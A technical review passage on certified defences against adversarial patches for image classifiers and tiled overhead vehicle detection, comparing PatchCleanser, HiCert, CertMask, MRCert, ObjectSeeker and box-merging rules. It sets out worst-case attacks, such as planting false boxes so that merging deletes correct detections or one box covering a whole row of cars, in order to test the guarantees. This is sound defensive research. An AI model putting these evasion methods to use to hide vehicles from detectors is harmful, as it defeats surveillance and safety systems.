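Adding mask positions doesn't always help. With five positions, two masks fit end to end along the car and leave only two columns in view, which is worse than with three. A defender can check this geometry before running the classifier. Even with the smallest possible masks, a pair can hide more than a third of the car, and certifying one crop would take nearly four million classifier runs. The defence needs fewer runs in use, because a clean crop takes only one run per mask when all the masked copies get the same label.

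### Results on photographs

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with 36 masks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels. Their best classifier was a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into blocks and relates every block to the others. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a certificate for the true label, was 66.4% for a square patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% for 2% and 59.0% for 3%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 84%, within a point or so of the undefended model. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide, or 8% of the image, and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, or a quarter of the image.

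The roof sheet covers 3.5% of the crop, close to the 3% patch in these tests. A vehicle classifier also has far fewer than 1,000 classes, which should help. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy against a 3% patch was 95.3%. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels before enlargement, it was 89.1% against a patch covering 2.4%. So a low pixel count doesn't rule out a certificate if the object fills enough of the frame. In the 64-pixel crop, though, the car covers only a fifth of the area, and the patch is likely to be on top of it.

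An operator who enlarges small crops for the classifier should apply the masks first. The usual enlargement methods blend neighbouring pixels, so some of the patch's colour would otherwise spread beyond the area the masks cover.

Speed trades off against certified accuracy. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached a certified accuracy of 62.2% at 672 milliseconds per image, and 44.3% at 79 milliseconds with fewer masks. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, estimate that many certified classifiers need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended one. Their design runs the first part of the network only once, computing each internal feature from a small part of the image, and applies the two rounds of masking to these features instead of the pixels. The fastest version is about as fast as an undefended transformer, and its certified accuracy is more than 18 percentage points higher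 than that of earlier defences with similar speed.

Certifying against several patches is harder than certifying against one. To handle two, the defender has to use every combination of two masks in each round, and the certificate has to hold for every combination of four. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch. On the 64-pixel crop with three positions per axis, three masks are enough to hide the whole car, so no car could have a certificate against two roof patches. Certifying against Woo and Lee's three ground strips would require six masks at once.

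### A warning instead of a label

PatchCleanser gives a recovery certificate, which guarantees the right label under attack. An alert-only certificate guarantees only that the defence will raise a warning if a patch makes the classifier return a wrong label.

Raising an alert takes only one round of masking. The defence warns whenever a masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. To certify a clean image, the defender checks that every masked copy gets the true label. If a patch later changes the label of the whole image, the copy whose mask covers the patch still gets the true label, so the two labels disagree and the defence warns.

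On the 64-pixel crop, one 29-pixel mask leaves at least 36% of the car visible, while two masks leave at least 13%. This makes alerts easier to certify. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, an earlier alert-only defence, using the same masks and a 2% patch on ImageNet. Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%, but lost some clean accuracy. When they tuned it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of around 60%.

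HiCert (Zhou et al.) can certify an image even if some of its masked copies are mislabelled, as long as the classifier's confidence in every wrong label is below a threshold τ. At test time, it warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, or gets the same label with confidence below τ. If an attacker's patch lies entirely under a mask whose clean copy was already mislabelled, that copy is the same before and after the attack, so its confidence is still below τ. HiCert therefore warns whether or not the copy's label matches the attacked image's.

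With τ = 0.8 and a 2% patch, HiCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 82.0%, compared with the classifier's clean accuracy of 82.5%. The simple rule, which requires the classifier to label every masked copy correctly, reached 69.3% with the same classifier. But HiCert raised false alerts on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 16.0% for the simple rule. Images that trigger a false alert still count towards certified accuracy. Without them, HiCert's certified accuracy falls to 42.4%, while the simple rule's stays at 69.3%.

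If each of the 159 objects in an average DOTA image had its own crop and the ImageNet false-alert rates applied, an analyst would get about 25 false alerts per image from the simple rule and 77 from HiCert. The rates would probably be lower for a classifier with only a few vehicle classes, but nobody seems to have measured them. An alert about a crop is still more useful than one from DetectorGuard, because the analyst knows which crop to look at.

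Zhou and colleagues also attacked the defences with patches up to 96 pixels wide, covering up to 18% of the image. At every size, the attack got past the simple rule for more than a quarter of the ImageNet images, and past HiCert for fewer than a fifth. These success rates are for one attack and don't show how the defences would perform against stronger ones.

An alert-only certificate still depends on part of the target staying visible. If one mask can hide the whole car, that masked copy shows only tarmac, and the classifier will label it "background". If an attacker's patch makes the classifier label the other copies "background" too, there is no disagreement to detect. HiCert can then certify the crop only if the classifier is unsure about empty tarmac, and a well-trained vehicle classifier should be confident about it. The operator could raise the confidence threshold τ until the certificate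 holds, but HiCert would then also warn about ordinary empty ground. At τ = 1 it certifies every image but also warns about all of them.

### One round with a vote

PatchCleanser's second round accounts for most of its computation under attack, and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops that round. CertMask's masks cover every possible patch position a fixed number of times, six in the main tests. If the masked copies get different labels and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

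With a vision transformer on ImageNet, the reported certified accuracy against a 2% patch was 75.5%, 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. For patches 130 pixels wide, which cover 34% of the image, Lyu and colleagues report 66.8%. This is the largest patch for which any of these defences has substantial certified accuracy.

However, the paper doesn't establish that these are certificates. Its theorems prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that the voting rule then picks the right label. Suppose there are 30 masked copies, and six of them hide the patch and are classified as "car". In the worst case, the attacker controls the labels of the other 24. If the patch turns one of these into "car", six into "truck" and 17 into "background", then "truck" is the only label with exactly six votes, so CertMask returns "truck". Such a patch may be hard to make, but a certificate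 has to rule it out.

The problem is even clearer when the masks cover each position only once, because the attacker needs just one copy with another label to match the correct vote. Yet Lyu and colleagues report their highest certified accuracy, 78.6%, for that setting in a comparison with 3% patches.

CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached at 2% with an alert-only certificate. That would make sense if CertMask's certification procedure only checked that every singly masked copy gets the true label, which is enough to certify an alert but not recovery. CertMask's result for 130-pixel patches is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because a mask has to be wider than the patch it covers, and certified accuracy had already fallen to 62% with 120-pixel masks.

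### Images that already carry a patch

Like ObjectSeeker's, PatchCleanser's certification needs an annotation that an operator doesn't have for a new crop, in this case the true label. The classifier's own label for the unmasked image could be used instead. But *MRCert* proves that if a clean image has a certificate and a patch changes its label, the attacked image can't get one, because the masked copy that hides the patch gets the original label, which disagrees with the attacked image's label.

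MRCert adds more masks to tell clean images from attacked ones. An image that appears clean gets a certificate if its label stays the same under every combination of three masks. An image that appears to contain a patch gets one if there is a single mask after which the label stays the same under any three further masks. If the label of a clean image stays the same under every combination of four masks, the image and all its patched versions will get a certificate. An operator would want this "round-trip" guarantee because it covers the crop that arrives from the camera, as long as the crop contains at most one patch and the classifier was right about the clean version.

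It is also much more demanding. The largest patch tested was 32 pixels wide and covered 2% of the image. At that size, MRCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PATCHCURE, and its round-trip figure was 15.6%. In a test on 500 images after a real attack, MRCert certified the correct label for 24.8% of the attacked images, while PATCHCURE certified none.

Four masks can hide most of a small target. On the 64-pixel crop, three masks of 29 pixels can hide the whole car. Four masks no larger than the patch can still hide about two thirds of the car, and there are more than two trillion combinations to check.

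### Letting slices of the image vote

Another kind of certificate, the ablation certificate, comes from classifying many small pieces of the image separately and taking a vote. De-randomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, is the best-known example. In its most common form, the defence keeps one vertical strip of the image, blanks the rest and classifies the result. It repeats this for every horizontal position, wrapping around at the edge, and returns the label with the most votes.

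A patch of width p can touch at most p + b − 1 slices of width b, the same count as for the features in DetectorGuard with a step of one pixel. In the worst case, each touched slice switches its vote from the true label to the strongest rival, which narrows the lead by two votes. The certificate therefore holds if the true label leads by more than 2(p + b − 1) votes.

The crop yields 64 slices. If they are 4 pixels wide, the 12-pixel patch can touch 15 of them, so "car" has to lead by more than 30 votes. The car appears in 48 slices. If the classifier labels all 48 correctly and the other 16 "background", the lead is 32, just enough. If it labels even one of the 48 "background", the lead drops to 30 and the certificate fails. Six of the 48 slices show at most three pixel columns of the car, so the classifier will almost certainly get at least one wrong.

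Changing the width of the slices doesn't help. A car of length L appears in L + b − 1 of n slices, so its best possible lead is 2(L + b − 1) − n. Setting this to be greater than 2(p + b − 1) gives

L − p > n / 2

and b drops out. The part of the car's length that the patch leaves uncovered must be more than half the width of the crop. For the example, 33 is greater than 32. If the sheet touches 13 columns instead of 12, or the crop is 66 pixels wide instead of 64, no certificate is possible. A car pointing up the crop instead of across it spans only 18 columns, so the defender would have to use horizontal slices or rotate the crop. A tighter crop would help, and so would car-free slices that split their votes between several labels instead of all voting "background".

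On ImageNet, voting certifies fewer images than masking. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, the original de-randomised smoothing had a clean accuracy of 44.4% and a certified accuracy of 14.0% against a 2% patch, and took 4.7 seconds per image. Later versions that use vision transformers are much better. *MRCert* lists one from 2022 with a clean accuracy of 69.3% and a certified accuracy of 38.3% for patches of nearly the same size. PatchCleanser, a masking method, had 83.9% and 62.1%.

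Simple voting can fail entirely against large patches. On a 224-pixel image, a patch 96 pixels wide touches 95 + b slices of width b. If b is 17 or more, twice that number is at least 224, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the prediction. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same limit for a weaker guarantee, that the true label stays among the classifier's k highest-ranked labels. At 96 pixels, the two existing voting defences for this guarantee couldn't certify any ImageNet image unless k was 1,000, the total number of classes. The paper describes such a patch as about a quarter of the image, but 96 by 96 pixels is 18%.

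This is partly because the older methods count the attacker's votes more than once. Suppose 17 slices give nine votes to "car", four to "van" and four to "truck", and the patch can change three of the "car" votes, leaving six. The older methods compare labels in pairs and give the attacker's three votes to each rival, so "van" and "truck" both reach seven and "car" could fall to third. But the attacker has only three votes in total and needs four, two for each rival, to bring both level with "car". CostCert, by Zhou and colleagues, compares the attacker's votes with this smallest total, and so guarantees that "car" stays in the top two. At 96 pixels, it kept a certified accuracy of up to 57.3% for such top-k guarantees. For vehicle crops with only a handful of classes, however, a guarantee that "car" is among the top two or three labels isn't very useful.

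### Proofs without masks, and certificates for single pixels

All of these methods need a masked or sliced copy in which the classifier still recognises the target. Interval bound propagation instead calculates the range of values each part of the network could take for any patch, and certifies the image if the true label scores highest throughout those ranges. It takes too much computation for ImageNet, according to Xiang and colleagues, but it runs on images of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of many vehicle crops. It was much less accurate than PatchCleanser on CIFAR-10 with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 47.8% against 98.7% and a certified accuracy of 30.8% against 89.1%.

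In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) use optimisation to get tighter bounds. They verified 91% of samples on one specially trained network, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. Their threat model divides the image into fixed groups of pixels and limits how much the attacker can change each group. It would have to be much broader to cover a printed sheet, which can have any colour and lie across several groups.

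A certificate for a segmentation model can cover individual pixels instead of a whole crop. According to *MRCert*, Yatsura and colleagues adapted de-randomised smoothing to segmentation in 2023. They also proposed certifying images after deployment. In principle, a certified map could outline a vehicle without a detector finding it first. But the share of certified pixels would be a misleading score for overhead images. Objects cover only 1.6% of the pixels in DOTA's second version, so a defence that certified all of the background and none of the objects would still score 98.4%. A useful test would count vehicle pixels separately, but a roof sheet would hide those pixels, and so would any mask large enough to cover the sheet.

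## Cutting a large scene into tiles

The Gaofen-2 satellite scenes in DOTA's second version usually measure 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, about 770 times the area of a 1024 by 1024 pixel frame. Running a detector on the whole image would take too much memory, so operators cut it into tiles, run the detector on each tile and combine the results. A patch can directly affect only the few tiles that contain it, so tiling protects most of the scene without masking. But combining the results can undo this protection, because a false box from a patched tile can cause a correct box from a clean tile to be deleted.

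### Cutting, enlarging and merging

Ding and colleagues cut the DOTA images into tiles of 1024 by 1024 pixels that start 824 pixels apart (the stride), so neighbouring tiles overlap by 200 pixels. Their software runs the detector on every tile, converts the boxes to scene coordinates and applies non-maximum suppression to all the boxes together, with an IoU threshold of 0.3, or 0.1 for rotated boxes. For the first DOTA benchmark, Xia and colleagues used a stride of 512 pixels and applied the suppression by predicted class.

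The tiles overlap so that a vehicle cut by the edge of one tile can appear whole in another. With 200 pixels of overlap, every object up to 201 pixels wide lies whole in at least one tile. At 0.05 m per pixel, that is ample for a car, but a 12 m bus is 240 pixels long and may be cut in every tile where it appears.

Akyon, Altinuc and Temizel (2022), in *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection*, turned this practice into SAHI, a tool that works with any detector. SAHI enlarges each tile before detection and merges the boxes by suppression at an IoU of 0.5. It can also add boxes from a separate pass over the whole image, which helps with objects too large for a tile. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5, in percent, for the TOOD detector with tiles that overlap by 25%.

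| Dataset and method | All objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|
| VisDrone, whole image only | 29.4 | 18.1 |
| VisDrone, tiles | 32.5 | 22.8 |
| VisDrone, tiles and whole image | 34.7 | 23.8 |
| VisDrone, tiles and whole image, detector retrained on tiles | 43.5 | 31.7 |
| xView, whole image only | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| xView, tiles, detector retrained on tiles | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| xView, tiles and whole image, detector retrained on tiles | 20.4 | 14.9 |

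Without tiles, the detector found almost no small objects in xView's satellite images. The SAHI paper's abstract gives a gain of 6.8 points for another detector, FCOS, but the paper's results table shows a rise from 25.8% to 31.0%, or 5.2 points.

Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, argue that such comparisons mix two effects. Objects appear larger in an enlarged tile, but also when the detector takes the whole image at a higher resolution. On VisDrone, whose images are typically about 1360 pixels long, the small model YOLOv10s reached an average precision of 33.7% on whole images at 1280 pixels, 35.0% with tiles added, and 38.5% on whole images at 2048 pixels without tiles. Standard SAHI was the weakest option, at 31.5%.

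DOTA's images are several thousand pixels wide, and training on whole images at 3072 pixels exceeded the memory of the team's processor. On this dataset, tiling with the team's own merging method beat the best whole-image result by 4.3 to 5.6 points for every detector. An operator may therefore be able to avoid tiling for drone images, but would find it hard to avoid for satellite scenes.

### How many tiles one patch can touch

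Let N be the width of a tile, S the stride and p the width of the patch. Tile number i covers pixels iS to iS + N − 1 along one axis. It shares a pixel with a patch that starts at position a only if iS lies between a − N + 1 and a + p − 1. That range has N + p − 1 whole numbers, so it contains at most

⌈(N + p − 1) / S⌉

multiples of S, and the patch can touch at most that many tiles along the axis. DetectorGuard's limit on corrupted features has the same form.

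At 0.30 m per pixel, the roof sheet touches 5 columns of pixels. With N = 1024 and S = 824, it can touch at most ⌈1028 / 824⌉ = 2 tiles per axis, or four in all. This maximum stays at four for any patch up to 625 pixels wide, and in 57% of positions the roof sheet touches only one tile. With the older stride of 512, it can touch three tiles per axis, or nine in all. Ten sheets in different parts of the scene can touch at most ten times as many tiles as one sheet.

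A scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels needs 144 tiles, 12 per axis. A single roof sheet leaves at least 140 of them unchanged, so the detector returns the same boxes there as it would without the attack. The patched tiles, at most four, cover no more than 3.4% of the scene. For cars elsewhere, this guarantee is stronger than ObjectSeeker's, because the boxes do not change and the defender needs no masks.

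Tiling does not help the car under the sheet, since every tile that contains the whole car also contains the sheet. For a car near a patch, the guarantee depends on where the tile edges fall. A tile with the whole car and none of the patch is certain to exist only when the patch is at least 823 pixels away along one axis, which is 247 m on the ground at 0.30 m per pixel and 41 m at 0.05 m. ObjectSeeker's lines need a gap of only 33 pixels.

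The guarantee also fails if any other step lets the patch affect distant tiles. SAHI's optional pass over the whole image always includes the patch, so in principle the attacker could use it to place false boxes anywhere in the scene. In the xView results, dropping this pass did not lower average precision on small objects and lowered it on large ones only from 17.6% to 17.0%. A patch can also change the values in every tile if the software stretches the contrast according to the scene's brightest and darkest pixels, so the operator should fix the contrast settings beforehand.

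Some tiling methods save time by processing only part of the scene. Becker and colleagues mention one that uses a small detector to pick out promising regions and skips the rest. An attacker could try to make the small detector skip a region with a car in it, so that the main detector never processes it. Skipping tiles is safe if the choice doesn't depend on the image, for example if a map shows that a tile contains only open sea.

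### False boxes from a patched tile

The operator receives the boxes only after the results from all tiles are merged. *Segment and Complete*, which introduced the heuristic defence SAC, shows attacked test images in which patches both hide objects and create false detections. A certificate must assume the worst case, where the attacker can make the detector return any list of boxes for a patched tile, with any labels and confidences.

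Suppose tile A covers columns 0 to 1023 and tile B covers columns 824 to 1847. A 15 by 6 pixel car at columns 900 to 914 appears in both tiles, while an attacker's printed sheet on the ground near column 1100 appears only in tile B. In tile A, the detector draws an exact box around the car with a confidence of 0.8. In tile B, the sheet makes the detector return a "car" box of the same size, eight pixels to the right, with a confidence of 0.99. The boxes share 7 columns and together cover 23, so their IoU is 0.304. This exceeds DOTA's threshold of 0.3, so the merging step deletes the correct box and keeps the false one.

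The false box still covers 7 of the car's 15 columns, which would satisfy a certificate with T = 0. This overlap follows from ordinary non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box only if a surviving box overlaps it by more than the threshold. The guaranteed IoU comes from the formula that Xiang and colleagues derived for far-patches, with the suppression threshold as τ. If the clean tile's box is exact, the surviving box has an IoU with the car above 0.3. If the clean box is one pixel too large on each side, the guaranteed IoU is 0.23 for the 90 by 36 pixel car, but the formula guarantees no overlap for the 15 by 6 pixel car. Raising the threshold to 0.5 raises these guarantees to 0.43 and 0.16, but leaves more duplicates in the output.

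The formula is too pessimistic for the small car because it assumes that the false box could cover the whole margin around the car without touching the car, which a rectangle can't do. Any rectangle that deletes the loose box must cover more than a fifth of the car, so a certificate at T = 0 still holds. The guarantee is lost with some faster versions of suppression, which let an already deleted box delete others, because the remaining boxes might not touch the car.

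Other merging rules change what the attacker can do:

- Class-agnostic suppression compares boxes whatever their labels. The attacker can place a "storage tank" box with a confidence of 0.99 exactly over the car, and the car's box disappears. The output then reports an object in the right place with the wrong label, which breaks any certificate that includes the label. Suppression within each class avoids this.
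- Some software divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box instead of the area of both. Becker and colleagues found this the best rule for merging finished boxes. But if the car's box is one pixel too large, a false box of 4 by 1 pixels can lie entirely in the margin. The ratio is then 1, so the false box deletes the correct one without touching the car. ObjectSeeker's rule divides by the area of the box being deleted, so a tiny box can't delete a large one.
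- Non-maximum merging replaces overlapping boxes with a larger one that encloses them. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) applies it to tiled photographs of insects, joining pairs with an IoU of at least 0.5 until one detection per group remains. The result always covers the correct box, so IoA can't fall. But if the software compares each enlarged box with the next candidate, every merge can double its length, and six merges stretch a 15-pixel box to 960 pixels.
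- Weighted Boxes Fusion averages the coordinates of overlapping boxes. Each false box that joins the group moves the average, so with enough false boxes the result could end up beside the car.

The merging method that works best on clean images may be the easiest to attack. Becker and colleagues' method, SCAHI, combines the detector's raw predictions from the tiles and from a pass over the whole image before choosing boxes. Each object's final score is the average of its whole-image score and its tile score. Where tiles overlap, the tile score is a weighted average, with lower weights near tile edges because predictions for cut objects are unreliable. On DOTA, replacing only SAHI's merging step with this one raised mean average precision by 2.3 to 4.0 points.

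Suppose the detector scores a car at 0.8 in a clean tile, but the patch hides the car in the whole-image pass. The final score is then at most 0.4. If the car also lies midway across an overlap between tiles and the patch hides it in the neighbouring tile too, the clean tile counts for only half, and the score falls to 0.2. The attacker can lower the score this way without creating any false boxes. Becker and colleagues did not test their method against patches.

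An operator can avoid most of these problems by never comparing boxes from different tiles. *Where Can I Park?* (2025), which maps disability parking from aerial images, assumes that no object is wider than 100 pixels and discards some boxes according to where their centres lie. With DOTA's tiles, an operator could keep only the boxes whose centres lie in the middle 824 by 824 pixels of each tile. These areas fit together without gaps, so each car belongs to one tile, and a false box from another tile can't remove it. Cars near a boundary may occasionally appear twice or not at all if the detector places the centre slightly differently in the two tiles.

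### Running ObjectSeeker on each tile

Cars that share a tile with the patch still need masks, and the order of masking and merging then matters. Suppose the operator runs ObjectSeeker on each tile and then merges the outputs using ordinary suppression with a threshold of 0.3. The patch is on a car's roof, and a good masked box covers 60 of the car's 90 pixels. The attacker first deletes this box by creating a false base box of 100 by 60 pixels that covers the car and a lot of ground. ObjectSeeker's guarantee allows this because the false box still covers the car.

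The attacker also makes the detector return a more confident box of 100 by 24 pixels that lies inside the large one but doesn't touch the car. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.4, so both survive the detector's own suppression if its threshold is 0.5. The merging step then deletes the large box, and no box covers the car. ObjectSeeker's proof covers one round of deletion, in which the deleted box comes from a clean masked copy and lies mostly on the car. In a second round, the deleted box can be one the attacker chose.

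The operator can keep the guarantee by applying the centre rule to each tile's base boxes and masked boxes, then running ObjectSeeker's pruning within the tile and deleting nothing afterwards. If the operator applied the centre rule last, the attacker could replace the good box with one whose centre lies outside the tile's middle area, and the rule would discard the replacement.

### Smaller tiles and closer lines

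ObjectSeeker's line spacing shrinks with the tile, from 34 pixels on a 1024-pixel tile to 9 pixels on a 256-pixel tile. The table shows the effect on the 15 by 6 pixel car with a roof sheet in the worst position. The scene is 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, and the smaller tiles overlap by about the same proportion as DOTA's.

| Tile width, in pixels | Ground width at 0.30 m | Line spacing, in pixels | Strip of the car still visible | Tiles | Detector runs |
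|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 307 m | 34 | none | 144 | 17,424 |
| 256 | 77 m | 9 | 1 to 3 of 15 columns for 56% of cars, otherwise none | 2,401 | 290,521 |
| 128 | 38 m | 5 | 3 to 5 columns | 9,409 | 1,138,489 |

The number of runs grows quickly, but each run on a 256-pixel tile processes a sixteenth as many pixels as a run on a 1024-pixel tile. The total number of pixels processed is within 5% of the same figure in all three rows. Bringing the lines closer together by cutting smaller tiles therefore takes much less computation than adding lines to a large tile, as long as the operator doesn't enlarge the tiles.

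With small tiles, the sheet still hides 22% of the car, and the limit for one-sided masks is still 5 columns by 6 rows. Enlarging a tile fourfold on each side turns that strip into 20 by 24 pixels, but the camera still recorded only 30 values per colour channel for it.

Enlarging an image can still help a detector use the pixels it has. In Becker and colleagues' tests on VisDrone, YOLOv10s rose from 38.5% at 2048 pixels to 39.5% at 2560, although both sizes exceed the typical image's own resolution. At 3072 pixels it reached 39.6%, so the last increase added little. These figures are for whole objects, not strips.

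Smaller tiles also remove context. A 128-pixel tile at 0.30 m per pixel spans 38 m of ground, which may not include the road or the row of parked cars that helps a detector recognise a car. Tiling limits the attacker too, since a patch outside a tile cannot affect detections inside it. Accuracy drops most for large objects. On VisDrone, TOOD's average precision on large objects fell from 50.0% on whole images to 43.6% with overlapping tiles, before retraining.

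Smaller tiles cut more vehicles at their edges. Without overlap, about 2% of randomly placed 15 by 6 pixel cars would be cut on 1024-pixel tiles, 7% on 256-pixel tiles and 14% on 128-pixel tiles. Overlap lets every car appear whole in at least one tile, but the detector may also draw a box around the cut part in the next tile. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the partial box has an IoU of 0.41 with the full one, so suppression at 0.5 keeps both and the vehicle would be counted twice. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026), which inspects circuit boards in tiles, flags any box within 16 pixels of a tile edge for special treatment during merging. An operator could do the same for vehicles, but a rule that deletes flagged boxes would need the same checks as the merging rules above.

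A cut can occasionally help the defender. If a tile edge separates the patch from the rest of the car, one tile contains part of the car and none of the patch, like one of ObjectSeeker's masked copies. An operator can't rely on this, because tile edges cross only a few cars.

### Computing time for a whole scene

Xiang and colleagues' published timings for 1280-pixel-wide images work out to about 19 milliseconds per detector run on one processor, and eight processors were 6.6 times as fast. The following figures assume that a run on a 1024-pixel tile takes the same time and that each tile needs 121 runs.

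| Scene | Tiles | Undefended, one processor | ObjectSeeker, one processor | ObjectSeeker, eight processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 10,000 pixels | 144 | 3 seconds | 5.5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Gaofen-2, 29,200 × 27,620 pixels | 1,224 | 23 seconds | 46 minutes | 7 minutes |

A drone that has to react in flight couldn't wait that long, and these times don't include merging, which could take longer than usual with so many masked boxes. Processing enlarged tiles would take far longer. If the operator cut the 10,000-pixel scene into 256-pixel tiles and enlarged each to 1024 pixels, the 290,521 runs would take about an hour and a half on one processor.

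More overlap also takes more computation. Reducing the stride from 824 to 512 raises the tile count for the same scene from 144 to 361, and the extra copies of a vehicle don't help if it has a sheet on its roof.

Computing time is probably not the reason researchers haven't tested certificates on overhead images. *RelationRS* (2021), a paper on aerial object detection, cut DOTA's first version into 20,012 evaluation tiles that overlap by 500 pixels. Running ObjectSeeker on all of them would take about 13 hours on one processor, or two hours on eight. DOTA's test labels are not public, so researchers would have to measure certified recall on the validation set, which has about half as many images.

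A single search of preprints in October 2026 found no study of tiled detection under patch attack, with or without a certificate, though it may have missed some work. The merging attacks described above are therefore possibilities inferred from the rules, and it is unknown how often a real patch could place a false box precisely enough to carry them out.

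## Crowded scenes and one patch per vehicle

False boxes matter most where vehicles stand close together, because one box can then cover several of them. The assumption that an image contains only one patch is also harder to justify in car parks, harbours and convoys, since every owner can put a patch on the roof.

### One box over five cars

Suppose five cars are parked side by side in bays 2.5 m wide, in an image with 0.05 m pixels. Each car is 36 pixels wide and 90 long, so the row measures 236 by 90 pixels. Every car has an ObjectSeeker certificate against a sheet on the tarmac beside the row. The certificate assumes that the attacker controls every box the detector finds in the unmasked image, so the attacker can remove the five correct base boxes and add one "car" box over the whole row.

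Each correct masked box lies entirely inside the large box, so ObjectSeeker deletes all five as duplicates. The output is a single box with an IoA of 1 for every car. All five guarantees hold, but the count has fallen from five to one. A higher certification threshold T wouldn't help, because the IoA is already at its maximum. The large box has an IoU of only 0.15 with each car, so the problem is visible when measured by IoU.

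Certificates for any number of cars together guarantee only one box. Boxes with different labels can't delete one another, so certificates for nine trucks and a bus in a convoy guarantee two boxes, one truck and one bus. The certificates set no upper limit on the number of boxes, because they don't cover false ones.

It is unclear whether a printed sheet could produce a box that covers five cars. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images*, tried a related idea on images from DIOR. Attacking only the labels lowered the recall of a Faster R-CNN detector from 90.3% to 61.7%. Adding a term meant to stretch every box towards the size of the whole image left recall at 61.5%, while a term that pushes each box away from its object lowered it to 55.8%. They argue that patches are too small to stretch a box over a whole image.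 Covering five cars takes much less stretching, so their result makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out.

In a harbour, an attacker may be able to hide a vessel without creating a false box. A ship 200 m long and 30 m wide, moored at 45 degrees to the image axes, has an upright box about 163 m square, and 77% of that box is water, quay or other boats. If a patch hides a tug moored alongside, ObjectSeeker compares the tug's masked boxes with the ship's correct base box and, if both vessels are labelled "ship", deletes the tug's boxes. The tug's certificate still holds because the ship's box covers the tug.

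### A guarantee that keeps the count

Xiang and colleagues built a variant of ObjectSeeker that closes this gap by certifying IoU, but only for distant patches. A masked box further from the blank area than 5% of the image's width or height (51 pixels on a 1024-pixel frame) probably surrounds a whole object, so the variant deletes it only if its IoU with a base box is above 0.8. It then removes duplicates among the remaining distant boxes using the same threshold. Boxes nearer the blank area go through the ordinary IoA steps.

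In the row of five cars, the attacker's large box has an IoU of about 0.15 with each correct masked box, so it can't delete any of them. The output contains the large box and five correct ones.

An IoU guarantee above 0.5 protects the count in general. Suppose one box B had an IoU above 0.5 with two cars G₁ and G₂ whose annotated boxes don't overlap. Then

|B ∩ G₁| > ½ |B| and |B ∩ G₂| > ½ |B|

and the two shared areas would add up to more than the whole of B, which is impossible. Every certified car therefore needs a box of its own.

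Requiring an IoU of 0.5 lowered YOLOR's certified recall against far-patches by 3.7 points on COCO, to 37.8%, and by 10.6 points on VOC, compared with the ordinary version at T = 0. With the Swin detector, the IoU variant's certified recall was 28.6% on COCO and 34.9% on VOC. YOLOR's average precision on clean COCO images fell by only 0.1 points.

The 90 by 36 pixel car keeps this guarantee even if its masked box is five pixels too large on each side. However, the guarantee requires a wider gap between the patch and the car than an IoA certificate does. A line must pass between them at least 51 pixels from the car, which is certain only if the gap is at least about 86 pixels. That is 4.3 m at 0.05 m per pixel and 26 m at 0.30 m per pixel. A sheet on the middle car of the row therefore removes the IoU guarantee from that car and both its neighbours, and sometimes the next car on each side.

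The method doesn't extend to patches on the target because every mask that removes the patch also hides part of the car. With a sheet in the middle of the 90-pixel car, even the finest lines leave only 33 columns visible. A perfect box around that strip has an IoU of 0.37 with the car, and possible deletion lowers the guarantee to 0.29. For the guarantee to exceed 0.5, the box would have to cover more than 62.5% of the car, and no one-sided mask leaves that much visible when the sheet is in the middle.

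Applying the IoU rule to partial boxes would also worsen the output on clean images. In the 0.05 m image, an average of 3.7 mask lines cross each car, and each line cuts it into two fragments, giving about seven per car. Most of these have an IoU below 0.8 with the whole car's box, so about six could remain as false detections. Xiang and colleagues conclude that certifying IoU against close patches and patches on the target will need better ways to remove duplicates.

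### Half-image masks in a full car park

ObjectSeeker has far more duplicates to remove in a car park than in a street photograph. If a frame contains 100 cars of 90 by 36 pixels, the detector could return about 5,600 boxes around whole cars and 740 around fragments across the 120 masked copies. In a clean image, ObjectSeeker removes nearly all of these boxes because each lies inside the base box of its own car.

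A masked box that spans two neighbouring cars is harder to remove. In the row with 2.5 m bays, it would be 86 pixels wide, and each car's base box would cover only 42% of it. ObjectSeeker compares a masked box with one base box at a time and needs a 60% overlap to delete it, so this box would stay in the output as a false detection. Comparing it with all the base boxes together would remove it. The guarantee at T = 0 would still hold with this change, because at least one base box would have to touch the car.

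Boxes that span neighbouring cars also affect ObjectSeeker's grouping step when a patch has hidden the cars in the original image. If the detector returns a box around cars one and two, another around cars two and three, and so on, these boxes link the individual cars' boxes into one group, and ObjectSeeker outputs a single box around the row. The attacker can deliberately cause such linking boxes in the masked copies where the patch is still visible.

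An operator who knows the ground sample distance could limit this by discarding, before pruning, any "car" box more than 5 m wide or long, and by refusing merges that would exceed that size. In the row of five cars, a box 100 pixels wide could delete the boxes of at most two whole cars. The published method doesn't include this change, which would fail for vehicles longer than the limit.

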